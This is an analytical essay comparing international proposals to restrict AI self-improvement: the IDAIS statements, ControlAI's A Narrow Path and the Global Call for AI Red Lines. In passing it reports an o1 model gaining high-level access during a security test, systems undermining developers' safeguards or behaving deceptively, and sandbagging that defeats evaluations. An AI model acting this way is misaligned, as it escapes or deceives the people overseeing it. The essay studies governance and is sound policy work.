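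Officials can apply a compute threshold before training starts, by estimating compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas they can usually measure capability only afterwards. But a compute threshold would miss an agent that improved by rewriting its own instructions and tools, since such changes may not need a large training run.

Next, national regulators would adopt requirements that match a common global standard, and access to global markets would depend on meeting it. An international audit would decide whether each country's regulations were good enough. If a country refused to adopt the standard, its AI companies could lose their customers in countries that had, which would give both the companies and their government a reason to comply.

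This mechanism resembles a trade rule, and it has two gaps in preventing self-improvement. The audit would examine a country's regulations, not its laboratories, so a country could pass while a laboratory secretly broke the rules. Detecting such violations is a separate problem. The threat of exclusion from the AI market is also weakest against the countries that matter most. Excluding the United States or China would be expensive for everybody else, and a government that saw self-improving AI as a military advantage might accept the loss of sales.

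IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The statement mentions three kinds of evidence. An empirical evaluation might consist of many determined but unsuccessful attempts to get a model to improve itself. A quantitative guarantee might be that the risk is less than one in a million per year. A mathematical proof would show that the system's design makes crossing the lines impossible. Empirical evaluations are the easiest to obtain but the weakest evidence, since a better method of prompting the model might succeed where the testers failed.

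The signatories wanted these methods ready before there was a meaningful risk of a breach. So that testing could keep pace with AI development, they recommended investing in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in automating the evaluation of models. Evaluation is part of how developers improve models, so a plan meant to restrict AI that improves AI would also automate more of AI development. The drafters saw a need for limits on this automation, since they called for "appropriate human oversight" of it.

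They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. This is the only number in the roadmap. Without a definition of safety research, a company could reach that share partly by relabelling work that made its products more reliable.

### What the statement leaves out

The statement provides for loss of market access but sets no fines or criminal penalties. It also does not specify what should happen to a system that has crossed a line. The Beijing signatories defined the lines that the Oxford statement had left undefined, but they did not repeat its demand for a shutdown.

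The statement refers to multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms but neither names an existing body nor designs a new one, so it leaves open who would carry out the international audit. It gives no values for the registration thresholds and no test for self-improvement. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have to decide for itself what level of ability, how much improvement and how much human help the line was meant to cover.

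Some of this was reasonable for a two-day meeting of scientists. A statement can establish that people from rival countries accept a principle, and officials can work out the details later. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, tried to move that work forward two months later at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. According to Concordia AI, he told ministers that agreed red lines also needed a network of testing centres, to detect when a system was approaching a line, and response protocols. A breach of a threshold might lead to compulsory safety research and human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe. His examples of the Beijing red lines were deception and autonomous replication, and did not include self-improvement.

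### Later dialogues

The Safe AI Forum has organised three more dialogues since Beijing.

| Dialogue | Other hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

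The participants in Venice concentrated on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They presented the result to policy experts and former heads of state, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers self-improvement only by reference to the Beijing statement. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in" that statement.

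Its main proposal is a Safety Assurance Framework, which sorts models by how close they are to a red line. Early-warning thresholds would mark the levels of ability at which a model might be about to cross it, and models below them would need only limited testing. The text gives no example for self-improvement, but if the red line were building an equally capable model without help, the threshold might be the ability to do most of the separate steps, such as preparing data, repairing training code and choosing experiments.

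Above that threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, as engineers in other safety-critical industries already do. The Venice signatories asked for more than tests because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which weakens the first kind of evidence in the Beijing roadmap. Independent auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. After release, automatic checks could shut a model down if somebody ran it in conditions it was not designed for.

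The framework also changes who gives approval. Under the Beijing line, any human can approve. The Venice signatories suggested that states could choose to require independent experts to approve the safety case before a developer continued training or released the model, which would move the decision outside the laboratory. The Oxford statement, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI published it, had already proposed this by calling for developers to satisfy regulators before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The experts in the Venice proposal would approve an argument about safety, not each act of self-improvement.

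The Venice text is inconsistent about when these duties begin. Its summary requires a safety case before a developer deploys a model, but elsewhere it refers to systems that developers "develop or deploy" and to approval before further training. The difference matters for automated AI research because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it, so a rule that began only at public release would come too late to affect that work.

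The IDAIS statement from Venice also filled some of the institutional gaps by proposing an international body to bring national safety authorities together. The body would ensure that states required registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. Over time it could set standards for verifying that parties to an agreement are keeping it. States would enforce the standards on each other through incentives and penalties, again with market access as the example. The body still had no name or legal basis.

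The signatories proposed global funds for verification research, supported by governments, philanthropists and companies. The research would seek ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets, through independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The Beijing request for a third of research budgets became "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, which is easier to agree with but harder to measure.

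Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement strong on what governments should do but relatively vague about the risks. That is a fair criticism of the Venice text on its own, though the Beijing list adds some of the missing detail. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when making policy. FAR.AI's account gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess.

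The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its participants were the first in the series to treat loss of control as something that current systems had begun to make possible. They warned, in a line IDAIS quotes, that certain existing systems were both able and inclined to undermine their developers' safeguards. The Beijing plan was circular because evaluators had to trust the system they were evaluating, and this had become a practical problem.

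According to IDAIS, the Shanghai signatories asked developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous tests and monitoring. They asked the international community to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. Neither IDAIS's summary nor the one in the *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, mentions self-improvement.

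The summaries show a change in the type of ban. IDAIS describes the Shanghai red lines as limits on actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them behavioural. The World Economic Forum (2025) had used the same term in March, in the essay that Russell co-wrote, and linked the idea to the Beijing statement. The essay's opening examples include unauthorised self-replication but not self-improvement. A behavioural line would allow a model that could improve itself, as long as it did not do so. This is easier to reconcile with the models that companies now sell, but it depends more on monitoring what systems do, and the signatories had just reported that some systems try to evade control.

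Self-improvement did come up in Shanghai that week at the World AI Conference, which followed the dialogue. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning argued there that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. He warned that once AI controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could go beyond what humans can predict or control. Concordia AI considered the speech notable because Zheng had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April. Two months after the conference, the Global Call for AI Red Lines reused the Beijing line as one of its examples.

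The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a host of the dialogue, went further towards a usable test. With Concordia AI, it published a risk framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". An accompanying report evaluated 18 advanced models against these red lines and indicators. The framework is close to what the Venice signatories had proposed, although the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested separate warning lines and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting. Like the exception in the Beijing line, the word "uncontrolled" leaves room for supervised automated AI research.

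The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four founders of the series attended and signed. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full declaration in Chinese and English. The declaration concerns terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. It contains no red line on self-improvement. The signatories mention loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems once, near the end, among the risks ahead.

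They probably chose the subject for its urgency, since they expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. The United States and China also share an interest in keeping such abilities from criminals, whereas a limit on self-improvement would restrict their own leading companies.

Two observations in the London text are still relevant to the Beijing line. The signatories reported that advanced systems complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. If "able to" is read strictly, that skill brings a system closer to crossing the line, since much of AI research is coding. They also warned that AI agents can help build new specialised AI models for biology. A model that did this unaided would be creating new AI systems, possibly with greater abilities than its own in that field, which is what the Beijing line was written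 to prevent. The London signatories discussed this only as something that makes biological misuse more likely.

Their remedy was firmer than the one in Beijing but narrower. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyberattack ability, and any model that exceeded one would be tested and could have its release delayed. The signatories wanted a legal compact to make this binding because they no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough. The delay would apply only to wider release, so a laboratory could still use the model to develop the next one.

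## A Narrow Path (2024): no AIs improving AIs

The Beijing red line lets a laboratory use AI to build better AI as long as people approve the work and take part in it. In October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting, staff of the campaign group ControlAI published A Narrow Path. It proposed forbidding AI systems to play a major role in improving AI systems, even with human approval. It also described enforcement in more detail than the scientists' statements had, proposing licences, limits on computing power and a regulator able to close projects down.

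### Twenty years without superintelligence

Andrea Miotti founded and directs the non-profit ControlAI. In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) started from the premise that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more powerful than people, so building a superintelligence could lead to human extinction. (Miotti's co-authors use the names davekasten and Tolga online.) They looked for measures that would prevent this for at least 20 years and that countries would adopt together, without one imposing its will on the rest.

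Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month. He said a fixed period lets planners ask whether a set of measures would hold for that long, when they otherwise tend to ask only whether each measure would help a little. According to the plan, superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years. Miotti thought governments might finish the necessary work in less than 20, but he wanted to allow for delays.

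The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that people can control.

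*A Narrow Path* puts its ban on AIs improving AIs in Phase 0, so countries would adopt it immediately, without waiting for the international institutions of Phase 1.

### Four safety conditions

Phase 0 sets four conditions, which are different kinds of rule.

| Condition | What it rules out | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | An AI playing a major role in making AI better | Ban on an activity |
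| No breakout | An AI that is able to escape its virtual or physical environment | Ban on a capability |
| No unbounded AIs | An AI whose dangerous abilities the developer cannot predict before deploying it | Duty to produce evidence |
| Limited general intelligence | An AI that is superhuman at general tasks | Ban on an outcome |

Miotti compared the condition on unbounded AIs to bridge building, where engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone drives over it. A developer can make a similar prediction for a network that only reads cancer scans, or for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody can yet do this for a general chatbot, whose developers may still discover new abilities a year after testing it.

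Miotti's example of a breakout came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The model was working on a faulty computer security challenge. It gained high-level access to the machine running the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, and he acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out.

He thought the conditions on breakout and on AIs improving AIs were especially important, because a system that violates either one can undo all the other limits.

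### Why the plan bans AIs from improving AIs

*A Narrow Path* gives two reasons for the ban. AIs improving each other at machine speed could set off an intelligence explosion, and people, who already understand today's systems poorly, could not keep up. The ban is meant to keep the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise.

The other reason, which holds even if no explosion ever happens, is that people could use AI to get around the limits on AI development. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size, and an AI then finds a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute. A laboratory could now legally build the system that the government wanted to stop.

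Efficiency gains of this kind are common. Miotti mentioned the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. Developers who adopted them got much better models from the same compute. He also mentioned that o1 gets better results by doing more computation when it answers a question, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

But people made both of these advances, so a ban on AI-driven research would slow the erosion of a compute limit but not stop it. To stay effective for 20 years, the limit would probably have to come down over time.

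The plan also cannot depend on AI being bad at research. Miotti expected AI to automate most human labour even if nobody built superintelligence, and AI research is a kind of labour. If he is right, AI systems able to improve AI will be widespread, and the ban will have to stop people from using them for that purpose.

### "Found systems" and "a major role"

The ban covers AIs that have "a major role" in the research or development that improves AIs. *A Narrow Path* limits it further with its own term, "found systems". People write ordinary software line by line, but a computer finds the weights of a large language model by mathematical optimisation. Miotti said such systems are grown, and that this is why people struggle to understand them or predict what they will do.

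In the interview, he summarised the rule as a ban on found systems improving other found systems. An ordinary training run would be legal because, although it produces a found system, people wrote the code that adjusts the weights.

The plan and the interview together give examples on both sides of the line.

| Case | Under the ban | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person improves an AI | Allowed | No AI is doing the improving |
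| Handwritten code optimises other handwritten code | Allowed | Neither is a found system |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, corrects typos | Allowed | The help is minor |
| An AI writes a trivial function | Allowed | The help is minor |
| An AI transcribes a meeting about AI development | Allowed | The help is minor |
| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Allowed | The ban does not cover chip design |
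| A language model trains itself by optimising its own parameters (weights) | Forbidden | It is improving a found system directly |
| GPT-4 helps considerably with the development of GPT-5 | Forbidden | Miotti's "clear case" |
| A researcher at OpenAI uses a language model to write code, then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems | Unclear | It depends on how much the model contributes |

The exemption for chip design leaves open one way for AI to speed up AI, though a slower one than better software.

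The researcher's case is the most common one in practice. Miotti noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already said they used their current models to speed up the engineers building the next ones. He described a spectrum on which the danger grows as people delegate more to a machine they do not understand. He wanted companies to have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and to teach their employees to avoid it. He would leave the edge cases to the courts, but courts usually rule after the event, so a laboratory might learn where the line was only after training the model.

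The Beijing red line would treat many of these cases differently, because it depends on whether people approved and assisted, while ControlAI's ban depends on how much the AI contributed. If GPT-4 had written most of the code for GPT-5 and engineers had reviewed and approved every line, OpenAI could plausibly have complied with the Beijing line but would have broken ControlAI's ban.

### The October 2024 exchange

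One critic summarised an essay they had just drafted against the ban in a comment under *A Narrow Path*, making two objections.

The first was that the ban adds little to the other three conditions, which already cover most of the ways an uncontrolled AI could come about. It adds protection against developers who accidentally create a dangerous model during an intelligence explosion and malicious actors who use AI to build one faster. The critic thought the likelihood of an explosion was controversial and that other measures would deal better with malicious actors.

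The second objection was that any line between major and minor help would be either too strict to adopt or too weak to matter. Programmers often let an AI draft a function that they could have written more slowly themselves, then edit it, so a regulator would have to decide how much time an AI can save before its role becomes major. The critic would have counted a function that searches for the best training settings as trivial, although choosing those settings is part of improving a model. Laboratories would push against the line wherever it was, because the ban interferes with their main work. The critic preferred a plan that kept the other three conditions, relied more on reactive policy and had a lower "safety tax", the burden that safety measures place on developers.

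The authors' side replied by asking whether the critic still found the ban too onerous after reading the detailed policy in Phase 0. They argued that the policy affects a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone, because it applies only to found systems.

In the last reply of the exchange, the critic said that "found systems" seems to include nearly every useful AI system today, such as ChatGPT, because developers find their weights by optimisation. If so, the ban was still fairly onerous.

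The critic was right about the ban's scope. Miotti himself gave ChatGPT as an example of a found system, and his example of a clear violation involved two models of the same family. The two sides were judging the ban's effect against different things. It affects little of the world's software but most of the AI that people now want to use and improve.

The reply did not address the line between major and minor help. Restricting the ban to found systems settles which systems it covers, but a regulator would still have to decide how much help is too much. Chatbot training shows how hard that is. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers commonly train a second model on a sample of human ratings to give the rewards. That second model is a found system whose only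 purpose is to improve another found system. A regulator who classed its role as major would ban a standard way of making chatbots polite and helpful, while one who classed it as minor would have to treat much other automated training as minor too.

The critic's first objection is weaker. The condition on general intelligence could replace the ban if regulators could tell in advance how intelligent a new system would be. Miotti complained that nobody can, and that compute is only a rough substitute for measuring intelligence. As long as this is true, AI-driven efficiency gains could push a system past the limit without anyone noticing, and a ban on AI-driven research would give regulators more time.

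Another commenter argued that enforcement would be weak because regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop improvements in algorithms. This supports a separate rule on AI-driven research, but it also means that control of data centres, the plan's most practical tool, does little to enforce that rule.

A third commenter checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction and judged about half of them accurate. The footnote for the claim that AI can rival humanity linked to an article in which ChatGPT took an IQ test, and another claim had no source. The commenter suspected that some of the unsupported claims were true anyway, and found the plan about as careful as other writing in the AI policy debate.

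### Licences and a national regulator

ControlAI later condensed the plan into briefs for policymakers, one for any country and others for Britain and the United States. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning each country's AI safety institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, into an independent regulator. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. The thresholds are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

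| Licence | Who needs it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Approval of changes, automatic if they do not significantly raise the model's capabilities |

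A data centre just below the compute threshold would have to run without interruption for 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The regulator would therefore have a long time to notice an illegal training run in a single unlicensed data centre.

Miotti described the same idea in terms of nuclear "breakout time", the time a country needs to make a bomb once it abandons its commitments. He also proposed a fairly high limit on each data centre's total computing power, so that anyone planning an illegal run would first have to smuggle in more chips. A developer could instead spread the run over many sites. Ten unlicensed data centres working together perfectly would reach the training threshold in under four months. Miotti replied that they would work together badly, because data moves much more slowly between data centres than between neighbouring chips.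 He would rely on monitoring and sanctions for the remaining risk.

Because algorithms keep improving, the plan adds a second trigger. Evaluators would give an AI the same tasks as human remote workers, and if it outperformed them, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Miotti considered this the natural danger point, since an AI as capable as a person can also do AI research.

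None of these measurements would show whether an AI had helped with the research. Two laboratories could run identical training programs on identical chips, one written by engineers and the other by that laboratory's previous model. To find out, the regulator would need records of how the staff worked.

The briefs therefore include the four safety conditions as separate prohibitions, which also apply to models below the thresholds. But the ban on AIs improving AIs now forbids one AI to build or upgrade others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The earlier wording limited the ban to found systems, while "particularly" only emphasizes them, so the ban now covers other systems too. The condition about a major role is gone, so on a literal reading a model that corrected a typo in another model's training code would break the rule. Elsewhere, the briefs describe the regulator's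 job as prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement", which would exclude most of the work that people direct. A company's lawyers could use that phrase to argue that the ban covers little more than the fully closed loop.

The broader wording also covers an AI agent that improves another by rewriting its harness (its instructions and tools). The original definition does not clearly cover this, because the new code neither comes from mathematical optimisation nor is written by a person.

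Under the general version of the brief, the regulator could respond to a violation by withdrawing licences, deleting AI systems and criminally prosecuting developers. Under the original plan, regulators could also close entire projects, fire teams and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The British and American versions leave out the list of penalties, but in all three versions of the brief a board of the regulator could order a model to be shut down.

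In the British version, ControlAI would give these powers to the existing AI Security Institute, under the science and technology department. In the American version, ControlAI proposes an agency run by commissioners from both main parties and possibly funded by fees from the regulated companies. The American version also gives a reason for the ban, which is to prevent "runaway AI development out of human control".

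The plan also calls for cloud providers and AI developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* pointed out that a company might hesitate to do this because it would be expensive. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if it did so without good reason, then noted that the plan's controls built into chips might already be meant to do something similar.

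According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those the organisation had briefed, publicly supported its pilot campaign for these measures in less than three months. ControlAI also drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and a UK bill followed in 2026. The organisation now lists automated AI research among the "precursors" of superintelligence that governments should prohibit. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, still describes *A Narrow Path* as its comprehensive policy proposal.

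### The international bodies of Phase 1

A national ban would be hard to maintain if other countries were using AI to move ahead. In Phase 1 of the plan, an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check that countries were enforcing the safety conditions and licensing their developers. It would also track the world's stock of advanced chips, which, like uranium, are physical and hard to make. Countries would monitor one another as well.

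Miotti thought inspectors could start with existing methods, since data centres are large and use a lot of energy. In time, chips might check whether a training run had a valid licence. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions.

The plan pairs this agency with a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), similar to the particle physics centre CERN. GUARD would do more advanced and riskier research than private companies could, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Once it had shown that a result was safe, it would share it with member countries. If GUARD could use AI to improve AI, the ban would amount to an international monopoly on the practice.

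The interviewer raised the objection that a system controlling what everyone on Earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti answered that people already accept such limits, since nobody may build a nuclear weapon in the back garden. He argued that controlling a few large data centres now would not affect ordinary people's privacy, whereas containing dangerous AI once it had spread to every home would require much more intrusive monitoring. This argument is strongest for training large models. AI-driven research also happens in the daily work of individual programmers, so a regulator would have to look more closely at what people do.

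Miotti thought the alternative to cooperation was war between nuclear powers. He cited the ban on biological weapons and the rules against human cloning as evidence that countries can agree to give up a useful technology. Both precedents are weaker than they look, because an AI laboratory can use the same software and staff for the forbidden activity as for its legal work.

### The Apart Research exercise

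In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a "policy sprint" to look for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces the project page of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six of the plan's Phase 0 policies. He rewrote definitions he found vague. He judged that the policies on what AI systems can do, including the ban on AIs improving AIs, were not technically sound. He also thought the licensing system was unfair, the plan did not prepare for rare and extreme events, and countries had too little reason to sign a treaty.

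Giftson proposed stricter remedies than the plan did, with oversight beginning at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Even then, he expected no guarantee against superintelligence for 20 years. A reviewer found the analysis thoughtful and pointed out that sandbagging, or deliberately failing a test, would undermine the comparison with remote workers. The entry came out of a short competition and is an informed opinion rather than a test of the plan, but the critic made the same complaint about vague definitions in October 2024.

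Another participant examined how the plan would work in China and doubted that a regulator there could be independent of the government. Local officials might also protect successful AI companies. Under China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. The participant recommended building on China's civil nuclear industry, where the regulators belong to party-led ministries but the IAEA carries out inspections.

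Both entries found the incentives for countries too weak. The order of the phases makes them weaker, because the ban would burden countries from the start of Phase 0, but they would receive GUARD's results only in Phase 1.

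## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines: self-improvement as an example

ControlAI's plan specified its own prohibitions and the regulator that would enforce them. Eleven months later, in September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, backed by a much larger group, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but left them to choose which ones. In their answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ), the organisers mention AI systems that improve themselves only as one example of a possible line, and they endorse none of their examples.

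### Launch and signatories

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at the UN General Assembly's anniversary meeting in New York. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society are non-profits that advise governments on AI. The third, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had helped to organise the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford.

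More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the campaign's web page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, listed over 300 people and 90 organisations. All four founders of IDAIS are on the list, as are Geoffrey Hinton, Gillian Hadfield and Xue Lan, who also signed the Beijing statement. The list also includes many people from outside AI research, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former president of Colombia.

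Staff of the leading American AI companies also signed, though none had done so in Beijing. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. By July 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also on the list. They signed as individuals, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign as companies, as the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did.

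These signatures are weak evidence of support for a limit on self-improvement, because the call does not mention one and the organisers warn that their FAQ answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". A research director could sign the call and still want AI to do as much of the laboratory's research as possible.

### A call without a list

The four-paragraph Global Call for AI Red Lines lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. It says that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that people will find it harder to keep control in the coming years. It calls for "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but does not identify any. The French version asks for a political agreement (*accord politique*), a more modest goal than a treaty.

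The organisers explained their reasoning in *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, their launch post on the online forum LessWrong. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Nothing prevents a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one, so the more careful companies are at a disadvantage. An agreement between governments would hold all companies to the same limits.

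The organisers also chose broad support over precision. When a reader regretted that the call does not mention human extinction, an organiser replied that they had left it out deliberately, because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They had also found that policymakers understood "losing meaningful human control" more easily. The same reasoning could explain why the call does not list prohibitions, since each one would have given somebody a reason not to sign. One supporter in the thread saw another advantage in leaving the list to negotiators, who would have more of a stake in lines they had drawn themselves.

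The FAQ is more specific, although the organisers say in it that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". They expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. The World Economic Forum had attached a similar disclaimer to its list of possible red lines six months earlier.

At launch, the organisers gave eight examples of red lines, four on how people use AI and four on how AI systems behave. One of those on behaviour would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

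The organisers could point to government support for some of their examples. China and the United States had agreed that AI should not control nuclear launches, and all 193 member states of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. For self-improvement, the organisers cite a consensus of "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", meaning the Beijing statement, and name no state that had accepted the red line.

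### How the example differs from the Beijing line

The example is not a copy of the line it cites, which IDAIS had published eighteen months earlier.

| | Beijing statement, March 2024 | Global Call example, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Autonomous replication or improvement | Autonomous self-replication |
| Amount of improvement | Any | "Significantly" |
| What people must contribute | Explicit approval and assistance | Explicit authorization |
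| Whose conduct it covers | Not specified | Those who develop or deploy the system |
| Building a new system | Covered if its abilities are similar or greater | Not mentioned |

The heading refers only to self-replication, so a reader who skims the list will not learn that the line also covers improvement. The Verge's report on the launch, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, opens with self-replication and the impersonation of humans as its examples. In negotiations, the heading could also lead diplomats to keep the half of the line about copying, which is easier to define and would cost companies little, and drop the half about improvement.

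The word "significantly" sets a minimum that the Beijing line lacks. This makes the rule much easier for companies to follow, since small automatic adjustments are common in AI development. However, the organisers do not say how much improvement is significant, or over what period. An agent that improved by 1 percent every week would be 68 percent better after a year, but a regulator who judged each change separately would never object.

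Dropping "assistance" weakens the line most. The Beijing line requires people to take part in the work, which rules out a fully closed loop, while the Global Call's example requires only their permission. The example also lacks the limit on speed that human participation would impose. A company could authorise a year of self-improvement in advance and have no further duties under the line until the year ended.

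Changing "approval" to "authorization" may be a small gain, because anyone can approve of something, while authorization normally comes from someone entitled to give it. The organisers do not specify who that is. If negotiators gave the power to a regulator, the example would become a licensing rule, which could be stricter in practice than the Beijing line. If they left it with developers, companies would be authorising themselves.

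The phrase "development and deployment" places the fault with whoever builds a prohibited system or puts it to use. The Beijing signatories described what no AI system should be able to do, but did not identify who is at fault when one can. Because the phrase includes development, a company also cannot escape the rule by keeping a model private and using it only to build the next one.

The organisers left out the Beijing statement's second sentence, which extends the red line to AI that creates new systems of similar or greater abilities. Without it, a model that trained a stronger successor would arguably not have improved itself. Laboratories mostly get better models by training new ones, so this reading would exclude the red line's main application.

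The example shares one ambiguity with the original. The organisers describe lines on behaviour as limits on what AI systems "can do", which makes this a ban on a capability. But the phrase about authorisation could apply to either the capability or the ban. If it applies to the capability, a company may not build a system that is able to improve itself without permission, but may build one that reliable controls prevent from doing so. If it applies to the ban, a company may build a self-improving system once somebody has authorised it.

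Another example, the termination principle, partly makes up for these weaknesses. It would prohibit developing AI systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. The organisers based it on the termination clause in the Universal Guidelines of 2018, but their version requires the off switch to exist before anyone loses control. A company authorised to run a self-improving system would still have to be able to stop it at every stage, including after the system had changed.

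The wording on self-improvement was the same on the website in July 2026 as in the launch post, although the organisers had revised other examples by then. They had added examples on children's safety and on AI that persuades people better than any human expert could, and had listed what the cyberattack example should cover at a minimum. They had not clarified "significantly" in the same way. Elsewhere in the FAQ they summarise the Beijing statement as restricting systems that can "autonomously replicate or evolve without human oversight", which is weaker still, since a person can oversee a process without having authorised it.

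### The question about superintelligence

In the comments on the launch post, a reader asked why the examples do not include superintelligence, which they considered the most important line. The reader argued that bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might not restrain an AI system that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. They also asked whether the organisers had left superintelligence out to win signatories, and whether leaving it out might make the subject seem less serious.

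An organiser answered that there should also be a line on the precursors of such a system, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement". This is the clearest public explanation of the example's purpose. The explanation is about the intelligence explosion, although the example's heading is about copying. The organiser did not answer the question about signatories.

The reader then asked how the line would work in practice. Laboratories already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, and even ordinary training could arguably count as self-improvement. If the line covers only fully autonomous improvement, a company could employ someone to approve the machine's decisions without scrutiny, which would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. Regulators would then need a way to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is. Even if they had one, the reader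 doubted that the rule would do more than delay superintelligence.

The reader suggested measuring the danger directly. Testers could give AI agents long practical tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project, and governments could ban agents that score above a certain level. Unlike with any rule on self-improvement, testers could apply this one without knowing how the developer had done its research. But it would ban agents for being good at running a business, which is what many customers want them for. Nobody replied to these questions.

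The example does not match the organiser's explanation of it. A red line on precursors to superintelligence would have to stop companies that want to build it, and those companies would authorise the work. As written, the example covers only systems that improve themselves without permission. It also would not apply if human researchers reached superintelligence with larger computers and better ideas of their own.

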